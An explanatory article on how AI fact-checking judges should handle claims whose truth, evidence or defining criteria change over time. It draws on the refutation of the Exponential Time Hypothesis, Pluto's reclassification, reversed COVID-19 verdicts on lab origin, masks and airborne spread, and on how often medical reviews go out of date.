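# Building AI judges of truth when ground truth keeps moving

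## What does it mean for the truth of a claim to change?

An AI judge of truth is a model that receives a claim, or another model's answer to a question, and returns a verdict on whether it is true. The verdict may be a label, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", or a probability. Developers train and test these judges against reference answers, which are labels someone assigned on a particular date. After that date, new people take office, scientists overturn findings and committees rewrite definitions, so a judge that agrees with every reference answer can still give verdicts that are wrong today.

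### How an AI judge works

Most judges today are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that come to hold much of the information in that writing. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in early 2022 cannot have learned who won an election in 2024. If a user asks who holds the office now, the model may name the previous holder without any sign of doubt.

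Retrieval is the usual remedy. When a question comes in, a program searches the web or a document collection and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then answers using both the question and the pages.

An automated fact-checker finds a claim worth checking in a speech or an article, gathers evidence about it, and gives a verdict. *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking* (Allein, Saelens and colleagues, 2023) treats the verdict step as a classifier, a function that takes a claim and a set of documents and returns a label. In this basic form, the function has no input for a date.

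A model can also judge other models' answers. It typically receives a question, an answer and a reference answer, and marks the answer correct or incorrect. Developers rely on such graders because nobody has time to read millions of answers. Some also use one model to supervise another's work, where there may be no reference answer.

### World change

In a world change, the fact itself changes. For a long time China was the most populous country, and now India is. *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, a brief from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), puts China at 823 million people and India at 558 million in 1970. It projects 1,426 million for China and 1,429 million for India in 2023, with the gap growing to more than 350 million by 2050. India was still ahead in November 2026, at 1,476.6 million, according to a UN Population Fund estimate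 reported in *దేశంలోని మొత్తం జనాభా 147.66 కోట్లు* (2026), an article in the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy.

Anyone who said in 1970 that China was the most populous country was right, even though India has since overtaken it. The mistake is to keep giving the old answer after the change. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang et al., 2025) reports an example from a 2023 test set in which the reference answer was still China, so a model that correctly answered "India" was marked wrong.

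The date of the crossing was less clear than which country was larger before and after it. UN DESA placed it in April 2023. Rajesh's Reuters story, *India to surpass China as world’s most populous country in April*, reported that the department expected India to reach 1,425,775,850 people by the end of that month. Population data are not that precise. Demographers told the Associated Press that nobody could calculate an exact date, according to Connected to India's *Population of India will overtake that of China by mid-2023, confirms UN*. The projected gap for the middle of 2023 was 2.9 million people, about 0.2% of either population. For some months, then, the claim was either true or false, but no available evidence could settle which, and "too close to tell" was the right verdict.

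Even the definite truth value depends on a convention about what counts as China. The UN's population figure for China leaves out Hong Kong, which has about 7.5 million people. With Hong Kong included, China would still have been ahead of India in mid-2023.

### Evidence change

In an evidence change, the fact stays the same but what people know about it changes. The clearest examples come from mathematics, because mathematical facts cannot change.

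3-SAT is the problem of determining whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies all of its clauses. The clauses are joined with AND, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with OR. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments, so the time needed to try them all doubles with each added variable. Researchers found faster methods, but the running times they could prove were still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant $\delta > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time $2^{\delta n}$.

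The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for any $\delta > 0$ the exponent eventually falls below $\delta n$. Anthropic published its own refutation on 27 October.

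So the claim "some algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time" is true, and it was just as true in 1999. What verdict should a careful judge have given before the refutation? *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes, unchanged, a post that Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, had drafted about two years earlier. The draft describes ETH as "widely believed". That belief rested partly on many people having worked on the problem without success, which Gasarch notes is not mathematical evidence, and otherwise on opinion. He finds P ≠ NP so persuasive because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and ETH had no comparable theorem.

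Other specialists were more reserved. An abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* reports no consensus on whether ETH or its stronger version, SETH, was true. SETH is roughly the claim that as the clauses get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all the assignments. Fortnow took a middle position in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), writing that researchers could not be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH but were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. The disproof came ten years and eight months later. Fortnow's wording has held up well because it separated what researchers believed from what they had proved and gave the forecast a rough time frame. A verdict of "refuted" on the subexponential claim would have gone beyond the evidence at any date.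 In 2024, a good verdict would have been "Unproved, and many specialists expect it to be false."

The refutation affected related claims in different ways. Researchers had used SETH to argue that the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a collection contains two vectors at right angles, has no algorithm substantially faster than comparing every pair. That argument now rests on a false premise, but as Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their implications false. On this evidence alone, a judge should change its verdict on the orthogonal vectors claim from "probably true" to "not enough evidence", not to "refuted".

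The result barely changed practical claims about 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates from OpenAI's paper that even the better version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The result proves that "some algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time", but not the similar-sounding claim that "we can now solve large 3-SAT problems quickly". Szeider also checks that the statement verified in Lean correctly expresses the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential. A judge needs this check too, because a proof checker establishes only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the English one.

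Two other conjectures were refuted in the same month as ETH, and Gasarch's old draft gives the same kinds of reasons for believing them. One was that no algorithm for 3SUM (do three numbers in a list add up to zero?) has a running time with an exponent below 2; Anthropic found one with exponent 1.9992. The other was that the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network can't be below 3; the new exponent, for whole-number weights, is 2.9995. People believed all three conjectures largely because human researchers had failed to find anything better, so it is not very surprising that all three were refuted together once AI systems joined the search. A judge that had treated the three as independent would have been overconfident.

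Changes in evidence rarely prove a claim true or false. For example, verdicts on the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory shifted even though the virus's origin was a past event that could not change, and nobody had settled the question.

### Criterion change

Pluto's orbit and mass have stayed the same since long before Clyde Tombaugh discovered it in 1930. For the next 76 years textbooks listed it as the ninth planet. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto doesn't meet the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the union classed it as a dwarf planet.

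This is a criterion change, because the standard for applying a word changed and a sentence containing the word went from true to false. New evidence played a part, since astronomers had discovered Eris, a distant body about the size of Pluto, and had to decide whether to call it a planet too. But no observation of either body could have settled the matter, because the question was what "planet" should mean. Some planetary scientists still prefer a definition under which roundness is enough, though they do not dispute any measurement the union relied on.

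Criteria also change where more is at stake. In 2017 American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Patients in the US with a reading of 135/85 now had high blood pressure, though their bodies had not changed. European guidelines kept the older threshold, so the same reading did not count as high blood pressure there. A fact-checker judging the claim "half of American adults have high blood pressure" needs to know which threshold the speaker had in mind, and cannot learn that from more medical evidence.

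### True claims and warranted verdicts

We can distinguish these cases with some notation. Let $c$ be a claim whose words have a fixed meaning, and let $s$ be the time the claim is about. The as-of date $t$ is the date for which the verdict is meant to hold, and $E(t)$ is the evidence that was public by then. Whether $c$ is true depends only on $c$ and $s$, but the warranted verdict, meaning the one a careful reasoner would give, also depends on $E(t)$.

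- **World change:** $c$ is true at one time $s_1$ and false at a later time $s_2$.
- **Evidence change:** $c$ and $s$ stay fixed, and so does the truth, but $E(t_1)$ and $E(t_2)$ warrant different verdicts.
- **Criterion change:** the same sentence expresses a claim $c_1$ under the old standard and a different claim $c_2$ under the new one.

Everyday sentences leave most of this unstated. "China is the most populous country" carries no date, so a listener takes $s$ to be the day of speaking, and the same words express a different claim in 2020 than in 2026. The two times can also be far apart. A claim about India's population in 1970 has $s = 1970$ no matter when anyone checks it, but later research may improve the best estimate.

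The word "public" in the definition of $E(t)$ matters too. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input. The public did not learn of any refutation until ten days later. On 20 October, somebody at Anthropic could have had good grounds for rejecting ETH, while a fact-checker with access to every published document had none.

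An answer can have warrant and still be wrong, or be right without warrant. Suppose that in 2024 a judge had to answer "true" or "false" to the claim that some algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time. "False" was the better-supported answer, but it was wrong. A judge that guessed "true" at random would have been right without any warrant. A test that compares answers only with what turned out to be true would score the guessing judge higher on this item, and training on that score would reward guessing. A test that rewards agreement with the experts of 2024 would wrongly keep marking "false" as correct after October 2026.

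Mathematics raises a difficulty for the idea of warrant. The refutation of ETH follows from axioms that mathematicians accepted long before 1999, so in a strict logical sense the evidence for it was already public, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would never have believed the hypothesis. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, a text on the website of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, discusses this problem. An observer with limited computing power cannot tell whether a hard formula has a satisfying assignment, and would assign a probability to the seventeenth variable being true in such an assignment even when none exists. It is therefore reasonable for reasoners with limited computing power, including every judge, to assign probabilities to fixed mathematical facts. For the same reason, $E(t)$ should contain the arguments that people had worked out and published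 by $t$, but not everything that follows from them.

### Valid time and transaction time

Database designers faced a version of this problem decades ago. A payroll system has to record both that an employee's salary rose on 1 March and that the clerk did not enter the rise until 20 March. Designers call the period when a fact is true in the world its valid time, and the period when the database contains the record its transaction time. A database that stores both lets users look up what the salary was on 10 March and what the system showed that day.

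Valid time corresponds to $s$, and transaction time comes close to $t$. In such a database, a world change closes one valid period and opens another. China's row ends around April 2023, India's begins, and both rows remain correct. An evidence change is recorded as a correction. The new row about 3-SAT covers all of time, but its transaction time starts in October 2026, and the old row is kept as a record of what people used to think. Criterion changes fit less well, because a row about Pluto needs an additional column for the definition in force, and few databases have one.

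Public evidence is also much messier than a payroll. It comes from many sources, documents disagree, and many do not show when they were written or which period they describe. Allein and colleagues tried to recover both kinds of time for 34,924 claims from fact-checking websites and the web pages that a search had returned for them. They took each page's publication date and the time expressions in its text, such as "mid-September", and calculated how many days each was from the claim's publication date. In the best versions, adding these distances to the classifier's input improved its score by up to 9% when every claim counted equally and by up to 15% when every label counted equally. These were small networks by present standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models. The team found a publication date for nearly all the claims but for only two thirds of the evidence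 pages, and current models would probably face similar gaps.

Even a visible date can mislead. A reference page by Langtree (2017), *World Population Data by Country and Continent Rank*, carries the note "Updated: 30 Aug 2026". Its summary still includes a forecast that India will become the most populous country by 2028, although the UN's date for that change was more than three years before the update. A retrieval system that sorts pages by date would rank this one as fresh evidence. The date is a transaction time, recording when somebody last edited the page. A judge that treats it as the valid time of every sentence on the page will repeat the outdated forecast.

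The table below follows one claim of each kind from an earlier date to December 2026. The last column shows how the judge should now treat the earlier verdict, since a verdict on the present doesn't cover this.

| Claim | Good verdict at the earlier date | Good verdict in December 2026 | How to treat the earlier verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China is the world's most populous country." (world change) | January 2022: supported. | Refuted. India passed China around April 2023. | Keep it, with its date. It is still correct for January 2022. |
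| "Some algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time." (evidence change) | January 2024: not enough evidence; many specialists expect it to be false. | Supported. AI systems proved it in October 2026. | Replace it. It was reasonable for its date, but the claim was true then too, and any conclusion that relied on its being false needs another look. |
| "Pluto is a planet." (criterion change) | January 2006: supported by customary usage; astronomers have no agreed definition. | Refuted under the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition; true on definitions that require only roundness. | Keep it, with its standard. The vote changed the meaning of the word and revealed no error about Pluto. |

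## What happened to the verdicts on contested pandemic claims?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies, fact-checkers and social media platforms gave firm verdicts on questions that researchers had only begun to study. They later withdrew or reversed some of these verdicts. Three well-documented cases concern whether the virus came from a laboratory, whether masks protect the public, and whether the virus spreads through the air. Datasets for training and testing AI judges include many claims from those years, so mistaken human verdicts can end up as reference answers.

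### Engineered, or escaped from a laboratory?

"The virus came from a lab" can mean that scientists deliberately altered its genome, or that it escaped by infecting someone in a research accident. These claims need different evidence, because an unaltered virus could also escape.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, separated the two claims early. In its *Intelligence Community Statement on Origins of COVID-19* (2020), dated 30 April, ODNI accepted the scientific consensus that the virus was neither man-made nor genetically modified. It said the agencies were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases. ODNI (2023) later defined laboratory-associated incidents to include infections during field sampling, so the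 term would cover a researcher catching the virus from a bat in a cave. It also distinguished engineered viruses from laboratory-adapted ones, which acquire random mutations as researchers pass them repeatedly through animals or cells.

The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact considered the claim that the coronavirus was engineered twice in 2020. *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020) checked a blog post from 3 February that called the evidence for engineering "irrefutable". PolitiFact read the eight publications that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then listed on its coronavirus page and found no claim of engineering in any of them. It concluded that the post was "unsupported by evidence" and rated it False.

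In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News that the virus was man-made and that China had released it intentionally. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, gave this claim PolitiFact's harshest rating, "Pants on Fire". Funke argued that any alteration would have left evidence in the genome, and that a group of biologists had looked and found none. He also quoted a World Health Organization (WHO) spokeswoman, the CDC and Anthony Fauci, the head of the US infectious diseases institute, who all favoured a natural origin. Funke acknowledged that none of this ruled out the escape of a virus that was being studied.

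The scientific argument against engineering was weaker than it looked, because a genome without signs of engineering could not rule it out. ODNI describes a 2017 dissertation by a Wuhan Institute of Virology student which showed that standard cloning techniques could modify SARS-like coronaviruses without leaving a trace. Other evidence still counted against engineering, since the agencies knew of no virus in the institute's engineering work that was close enough to have become the pandemic virus.

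On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact added editor's notes to both articles, explaining that scientists now disputed its sources' assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. It removed the September fact-check from its database and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". It kept the February fact-check and its False rating, saying the claim lacked evidence, although the two claims were nearly identical.

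Part of the explanation may be that PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so "False" can mean that the speaker failed to support a claim, which is a lower bar than disproving it. A dataset that converts every "False" into "refuted" loses this distinction. Fact-checkers also lack a common way of handling corrections. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a study of European fact-checkers which found that correction practices depended more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms.

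### Facebook's removal rule

Facebook acted on such verdicts across its whole platform. Secondary sources disagree about when it began removing the laboratory claim, but the company kept a dated log of its policy. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, first posted on 16 April 2020, Rosen (2020) explained that Facebook put warnings on posts that fact-checkers had rated false and reduced their distribution. It removed only misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. In an update on 8 February 2021, Facebook added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to the claims it would remove. On 26 May, 107 days later, it announced that it would stop removing that claim.

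*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) instead dates the removals to April 2020, citing The Guardian. That date conflicts with the log and with Facebook's treatment of the Yan interview. According to Funke, Facebook labelled the clip false in September 2020, after people had shared it tens of thousands of times from the programme's official page. The April date may come from the log, which shows its original publication date below the later updates.

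Press reports also blurred what Facebook had banned. Facebook's own wording covered only claims that the virus was manufactured. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described a ban on posts suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory", which would include an accidental escape. Associated Press (2021) gave the correct month, February, but said the ban covered claims that the virus was created in a Chinese laboratory. An AI judge that learned about the policy from news coverage could easily conclude that Facebook had once declared the escape hypothesis false.

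The public evidence $E(t)$ on the engineering claim was almost the same in May 2021 as in February. In March, a joint mission of Chinese and international experts reported that it had not found an infected animal, which slightly weakened the case for a natural origin but did not show that anybody had built the virus. Doucleff (2021), in *New Analysis Reveals Fresh Clues About The Origins Of COVID-19*, reported that a group of scientists published a letter in the journal Science in mid-May asking for the laboratory hypothesis to be taken seriously, and that President Biden then ordered the intelligence agencies to intensify their work. The letter contained no new data. Facebook's reversal in May was therefore mostly a correction of its overconfidence in February, rather than a response to a change in evidence or criterion.

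The WHO's position moved in a similar way. National Geographic's *We still don't know the origins of the coronavirus* reports that the joint mission rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and direct spread from bats "possible to likely". The mission rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". McCarthy's *‘It may be our last chance’* reports that WHO officials wrote in Science that October that a laboratory accident could not be ruled out until there was sufficient evidence. They still had not obtained the laboratories' records, but they had stopped treating the absence of those records as a reason to dismiss the hypothesis.

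### Later assessments of the virus's origin

New evidence in 2022 favoured an animal origin. Two studies in *Science* mapped the homes of the earliest known patients and found them clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wildlife. In 2024, a study in *Cell* found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of that market. One of the researchers, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, had signed the May 2021 letter but backed away from the laboratory hypothesis within two months. In 2022 he estimated that a laboratory outbreak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such a cluster by coincidence, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). His estimate assumes the early case data are representative, and critics point out that the Chinese government supplied incomplete data. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

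The intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 despite having the same evidence. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, from August 2021, attributes most of the disagreement to how the agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications, and to gaps in both. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was undecided in 2023 but in January 2025 judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. CBS News quoted its statement that it held this view with low confidence and still found both explanations plausible. *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that sued for the records, mentions news reports that the CIA's shift was not based on new intelligence.

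The WHO's scientific advisory group spent more than three years studying where SARS-CoV-2 came from. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) treats accident and deliberate manipulation as separate hypotheses and finds an animal origin the best supported. According to WHO (2025), China had not shared the early genetic sequences, market details and laboratory information it had been asked for. In February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated their conclusion in *COVID's origins*, a comment in Nature, and wrote that certainty was impossible without more data.

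The US government has adopted the opposite position. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of documents, and ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described gain-of-function research in Wuhan (experiments that give a virus new abilities) as "widely viewed" as the source of an unintentional leak. But one of the documents, a May 2020 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave equal weight to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* notes that this report did not conclude that the virus had been engineered or had leaked, and that the press release went further than the records.

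| Date and body | Was the virus engineered? | Did it escape through a research accident? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020, ODNI | No, in line with scientific consensus. | Under examination, along with infected animals. |
| August 2021, ODNI | Most agencies: probably not, with low confidence. Two: not enough evidence. | One agency: most likely, with moderate confidence. Four and the National Intelligence Council: natural exposure more likely, with low confidence. Three undecided. |
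| June 2023, ODNI | Almost all agencies: no. | Department of Energy and FBI: most likely. Four others and the Council: natural exposure. CIA and one other undecided. |
| January 2025, CIA | Not addressed separately in its public statement. | A research-related origin is more likely, with low confidence. |
| June 2025, WHO advisory group | No scientific evidence favours manipulation over natural mutation. | Neither ruled out nor proved; an animal origin has the best support. |
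| June 2026, ODNI | Implied, by naming gain-of-function research as the source. | Yes. |

In December 2026, a good verdict on the claim that the virus escaped from a laboratory is "not enough evidence; most of the published science favours an animal origin". The verdict on the claim that it was engineered should lean further towards "no". Lu and Setiawan use the engineering claim to illustrate how a model can recall the eventual answer instead of reasoning from the evidence available at the time. Their concern is sound, but the claim is still unsettled, so a model that "remembers" an answer has probably memorised a change of policy.

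A model with an outdated sense of the current date can also reach a wrong verdict. Feedbagel's summary *Fictional ODNI Release Alleges Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research as COVID-19 Source*, apparently written by a language model, called the genuine June 2026 press release fabricated or satirical, partly because it referred to "a future date (2026)". There were good reasons to doubt some of the release's assertions, but the year was not one of them.

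### Masks for the public

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "not effective" in preventing the general public from catching the virus. In the same tweet, he warned that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not keep their distance. The WHO waited until 5 June to advise governments to encourage masks where transmission was widespread.

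The main new evidence was that people could infect others before they had symptoms, or without ever having any, which gave apparently healthy people a reason to wear masks. Direct evidence from trials had barely changed, and the WHO acknowledged in June that it still had no high-quality direct evidence for masking healthy people in the community. It now accepted indirect evidence it had found insufficient two months earlier.

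The criterion changed along with the evidence. In February, "effective" meant that a mask protected its wearer, while the April advice was mainly about protecting other people from the wearer. A judge that compares "masks are not effective" from February with "masks are effective" from June is comparing answers to different questions.

The dispute returned in January 2023, when Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. For masks in the community, the reviewers pooled six trials, with 13,919 participants in total, that used laboratory tests to confirm influenza or COVID-19. The risk of infection in the mask groups was 1.01 times the risk in the other groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. That range includes both a 28% reduction in risk, which would matter a great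 deal in a pandemic, and a 42% increase. The reviewers concluded that masks "probably" made little or no difference, but said that bias in the trials and low adherence prevented firm conclusions.

Many commentators took this to mean that masks do not work. The lead author, Tom Jefferson, encouraged that interpretation by telling an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference. In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that interpretation inaccurate and misleading. She explained that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of infection, and that the results were inconclusive.

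In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, researchers distributed and promoted masks, which raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test fell by about 9%. That is the effect of a programme that changed the behaviour of about three in ten people, so it doesn't show how much protection a well-fitted mask gives its wearer. A judge can't give a verdict on "masks don't work" until the claim specifies a type of mask, a setting and an outcome.

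### Transmission through the air

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and through droplets, which fall to the ground within about a metre. A scientific brief it issued at about the same time noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. But investigators who mostly trace close contacts will mostly find infections among them. The Chinese data couldn't show whether those infections came from droplets or from small inhaled particles, because people standing near each other are exposed to both.

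Evidence of infection at longer range was already accumulating. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, 53 of the 61 people present became confirmed or probable cases. In July, 239 scientists backed an open appeal to health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO responded within days that it could not rule out such transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. By the end of April 2021, its public guidance described infectious aerosols that remain in the air or travel farther than a metre, and that December it used the word "airborne".

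Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne". Infection-control specialists traditionally called a disease airborne if it spread over long distances in particles of up to 5 micrometres, as measles does. Aerosol physicists objected that much larger particles can also float long enough for someone to inhale them. In April 2024 the WHO published new terminology, agreed with several public health agencies, that drops the size limit. Under the new terms, people emit "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes, and airborne transmission includes inhaling them at short or long range.

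In this case, too, both the evidence and the definition changed, but the new definition does not excuse the original statement. The choir outbreak is hard to explain without spread across a room, which also counted as airborne under the old terminology. The accurate verdict in March 2020 was that nobody had established how much of the spread was airborne, but the WHO ruled out airborne spread in capital letters.

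### Why the verdicts went wrong

One explanation is that the judges treated a lack of evidence as a refutation. This closely fits the airborne case, where the WHO turned "not reported" into "not airborne". It also fits the early advice on masks and PolitiFact's February 2020 rating. Missing evidence counts against a claim when someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it. Nobody had run a large trial of community masking against COVID-19 by February 2020, so the absence of a positive result was almost no evidence against masking.

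This explains less about the September 2020 fact-check, which offered a positive argument against engineering. That argument claimed more than a genome could show, and statements from health agencies made it look stronger than it was. Three institutions repeating the same view are not three pieces of evidence if they all rely on the same few genetic analyses. Facebook depended on institutions even more directly. It consulted health organisations including the WHO before imposing its ban and public health experts before lifting it, and it mentioned no finding about the virus in either announcement.

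Relying on institutions is often reasonable, since a platform can't run its own virology laboratory, but it is a mistake to record an institution's position as fact. "The WHO advises against masks for healthy people" was true in April 2020 and false by the end of June. Storing that advice as "masks do not help healthy people" turned it into an error that no later WHO announcement would obviously correct.

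### The case for firm verdicts

Defenders of the original verdicts can point out that people were dying, and that someone about to drink bleach can read a hedged answer as permission. Most debunked claims of this sort have also stayed false. Facebook's February 2021 announcement gave four examples of claims it would remove, and the company later withdrew the ban on one of them, that the virus was man-made. Two others, that vaccines cause autism and that catching the disease is safer than vaccination, remain false as general claims. The fourth, that vaccines do not prevent the disease, is less simple because protection against infection fell when the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, although protection against severe illness held up much better. Facebook chose these four examples itself, so they can't show how often verdicts were reversed. Estimating that would require following up a random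 sample of the thousands of fact-checks from that period.

Time pressure is a weak defence for the verdicts on a laboratory origin, because no patient's treatment in 2020 depended on whether the virus had been engineered. A verdict of "no good evidence for this" would have countered the Yan interview without committing anybody to the opposite claim. With airborne spread, urgency was a reason not to rule it out, because opening windows is easy and a false "not airborne" verdict discouraged people from doing it. The defence is strongest for masks, because officials faced a real shortage. Even then, they could have asked the public to leave masks for hospitals without telling people that masks would not help them.

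Overcorrecting also does harm. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), scientists who favour a natural origin argue that false balance in reporting has fed conspiracy theories. They have a point, because "unresolved" does not mean "equally likely", and a verdict that lists both hypotheses without their relative support misleads readers about the published evidence.

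### Classifiers trained on pandemic labels

Automation makes it harder to take back a verdict. Facebook used software to find copies of stories that its fact-checking partners had debunked. Rosen reports that Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, based on some 4,000 fact-checking articles, and on about 50 million in April, based on some 7,500. That is roughly 10,000 posts per article in March and 6,700 in April. When a fact-checker revises one of those articles, the platform has to find all the copies again.

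A trained classifier makes this more difficult because it does not link each prediction to the fact-check behind it. If most training posts that mention a Wuhan laboratory are labelled "false", the classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of falsehood. It would then flag a 2023 post that accurately reports the FBI's assessment. Zhu and colleagues documented this mechanism in fake-news detectors in 2022. According to Lu and Setiawan's summary, Zhu's team traced errors to associations between names and labels that had held in the past but did not hold for later events.

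Martin Müller and Marcel Salathé found a related failure in 2020 in classifiers that sorted tweets by their attitude to vaccines. Attitudes worsened considerably during the first year of the pandemic, but classifiers trained on pre-pandemic tweets would have missed most of the decline because people had begun to discuss vaccines differently. Classifiers of attitude are easier to repair than classifiers of truth, because annotators can label new tweets for retraining. New labels for the laboratory claim would have helped only if annotators had stopped writing "false" when they meant "unproved".

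## How often do scientific findings change, and do models notice?

The pandemic verdicts are well documented because they became controversies, so they can't show how often findings change in ordinary science. Medicine has better figures. Its researchers publish systematic reviews, in which they gather all the studies they can find on a question and weigh them by a method fixed beforehand. They often repeat these reviews some years later.

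### How soon reviews need updating

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for the first sign that each needed updating. Some signs were numerical: new trials made a main result gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the estimated effect by at least half. Others were changes in wording, such as a warning about a newly discovered harm. To find these, the team compared each review with later reviews, guidelines, textbooks and "pivotal" trials. In an appendix, Shojania (2007) defined a pivotal trial as one at least three times the size of the largest before it, or one published in any of five leading medical journals.

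The median review lasted 5.5 years before a sign appeared, but 23% lasted less than two years. For 7%, the sign appeared before the review was published. That can happen because months or years pass between the reviewers' last search for studies and publication. Only 4% of reviews showed a sign within a year of the search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. A judge should therefore use the search date as a review's as-of date.

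All 100 reviews covered drugs, devices or procedures tested in controlled trials, and all had appeared in ACP Journal Club, a digest of research that matters to practising doctors. Research on such questions moves quickly. Reviews of heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Reviews of questions that few people still study would probably go out of date more slowly.

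A review can also need updating without its conclusion being wrong. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, examined 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017 the reviewers had updated 293. Of the 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome, 77 added new trials and only 8 (4%) reported a different conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites a similar range of 3% to 9% from earlier research. Updates that changed the conclusion took a median of 48 months to appear, compared with 33 for those that did not.

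If a judge relies on a five-year-old review like those in Shojania's sample, there is nearly an even chance that a careful expert would now add something important. The main conclusion is much less likely to have changed.

### How often trials overturn medical practice

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or less intensive one. For example, national guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. But in a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more adverse events.

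*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the original articles published in one high-impact journal from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established medical practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive. The 40% figure can't be generalized to all medical practices, because large trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them on practices that somebody already doubts, and because leading journals favor surprising results.

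The rate also varies widely between samples. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017, or 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. A similar search of oncology journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4% of all the trials and 13% of those that tested an established practice.

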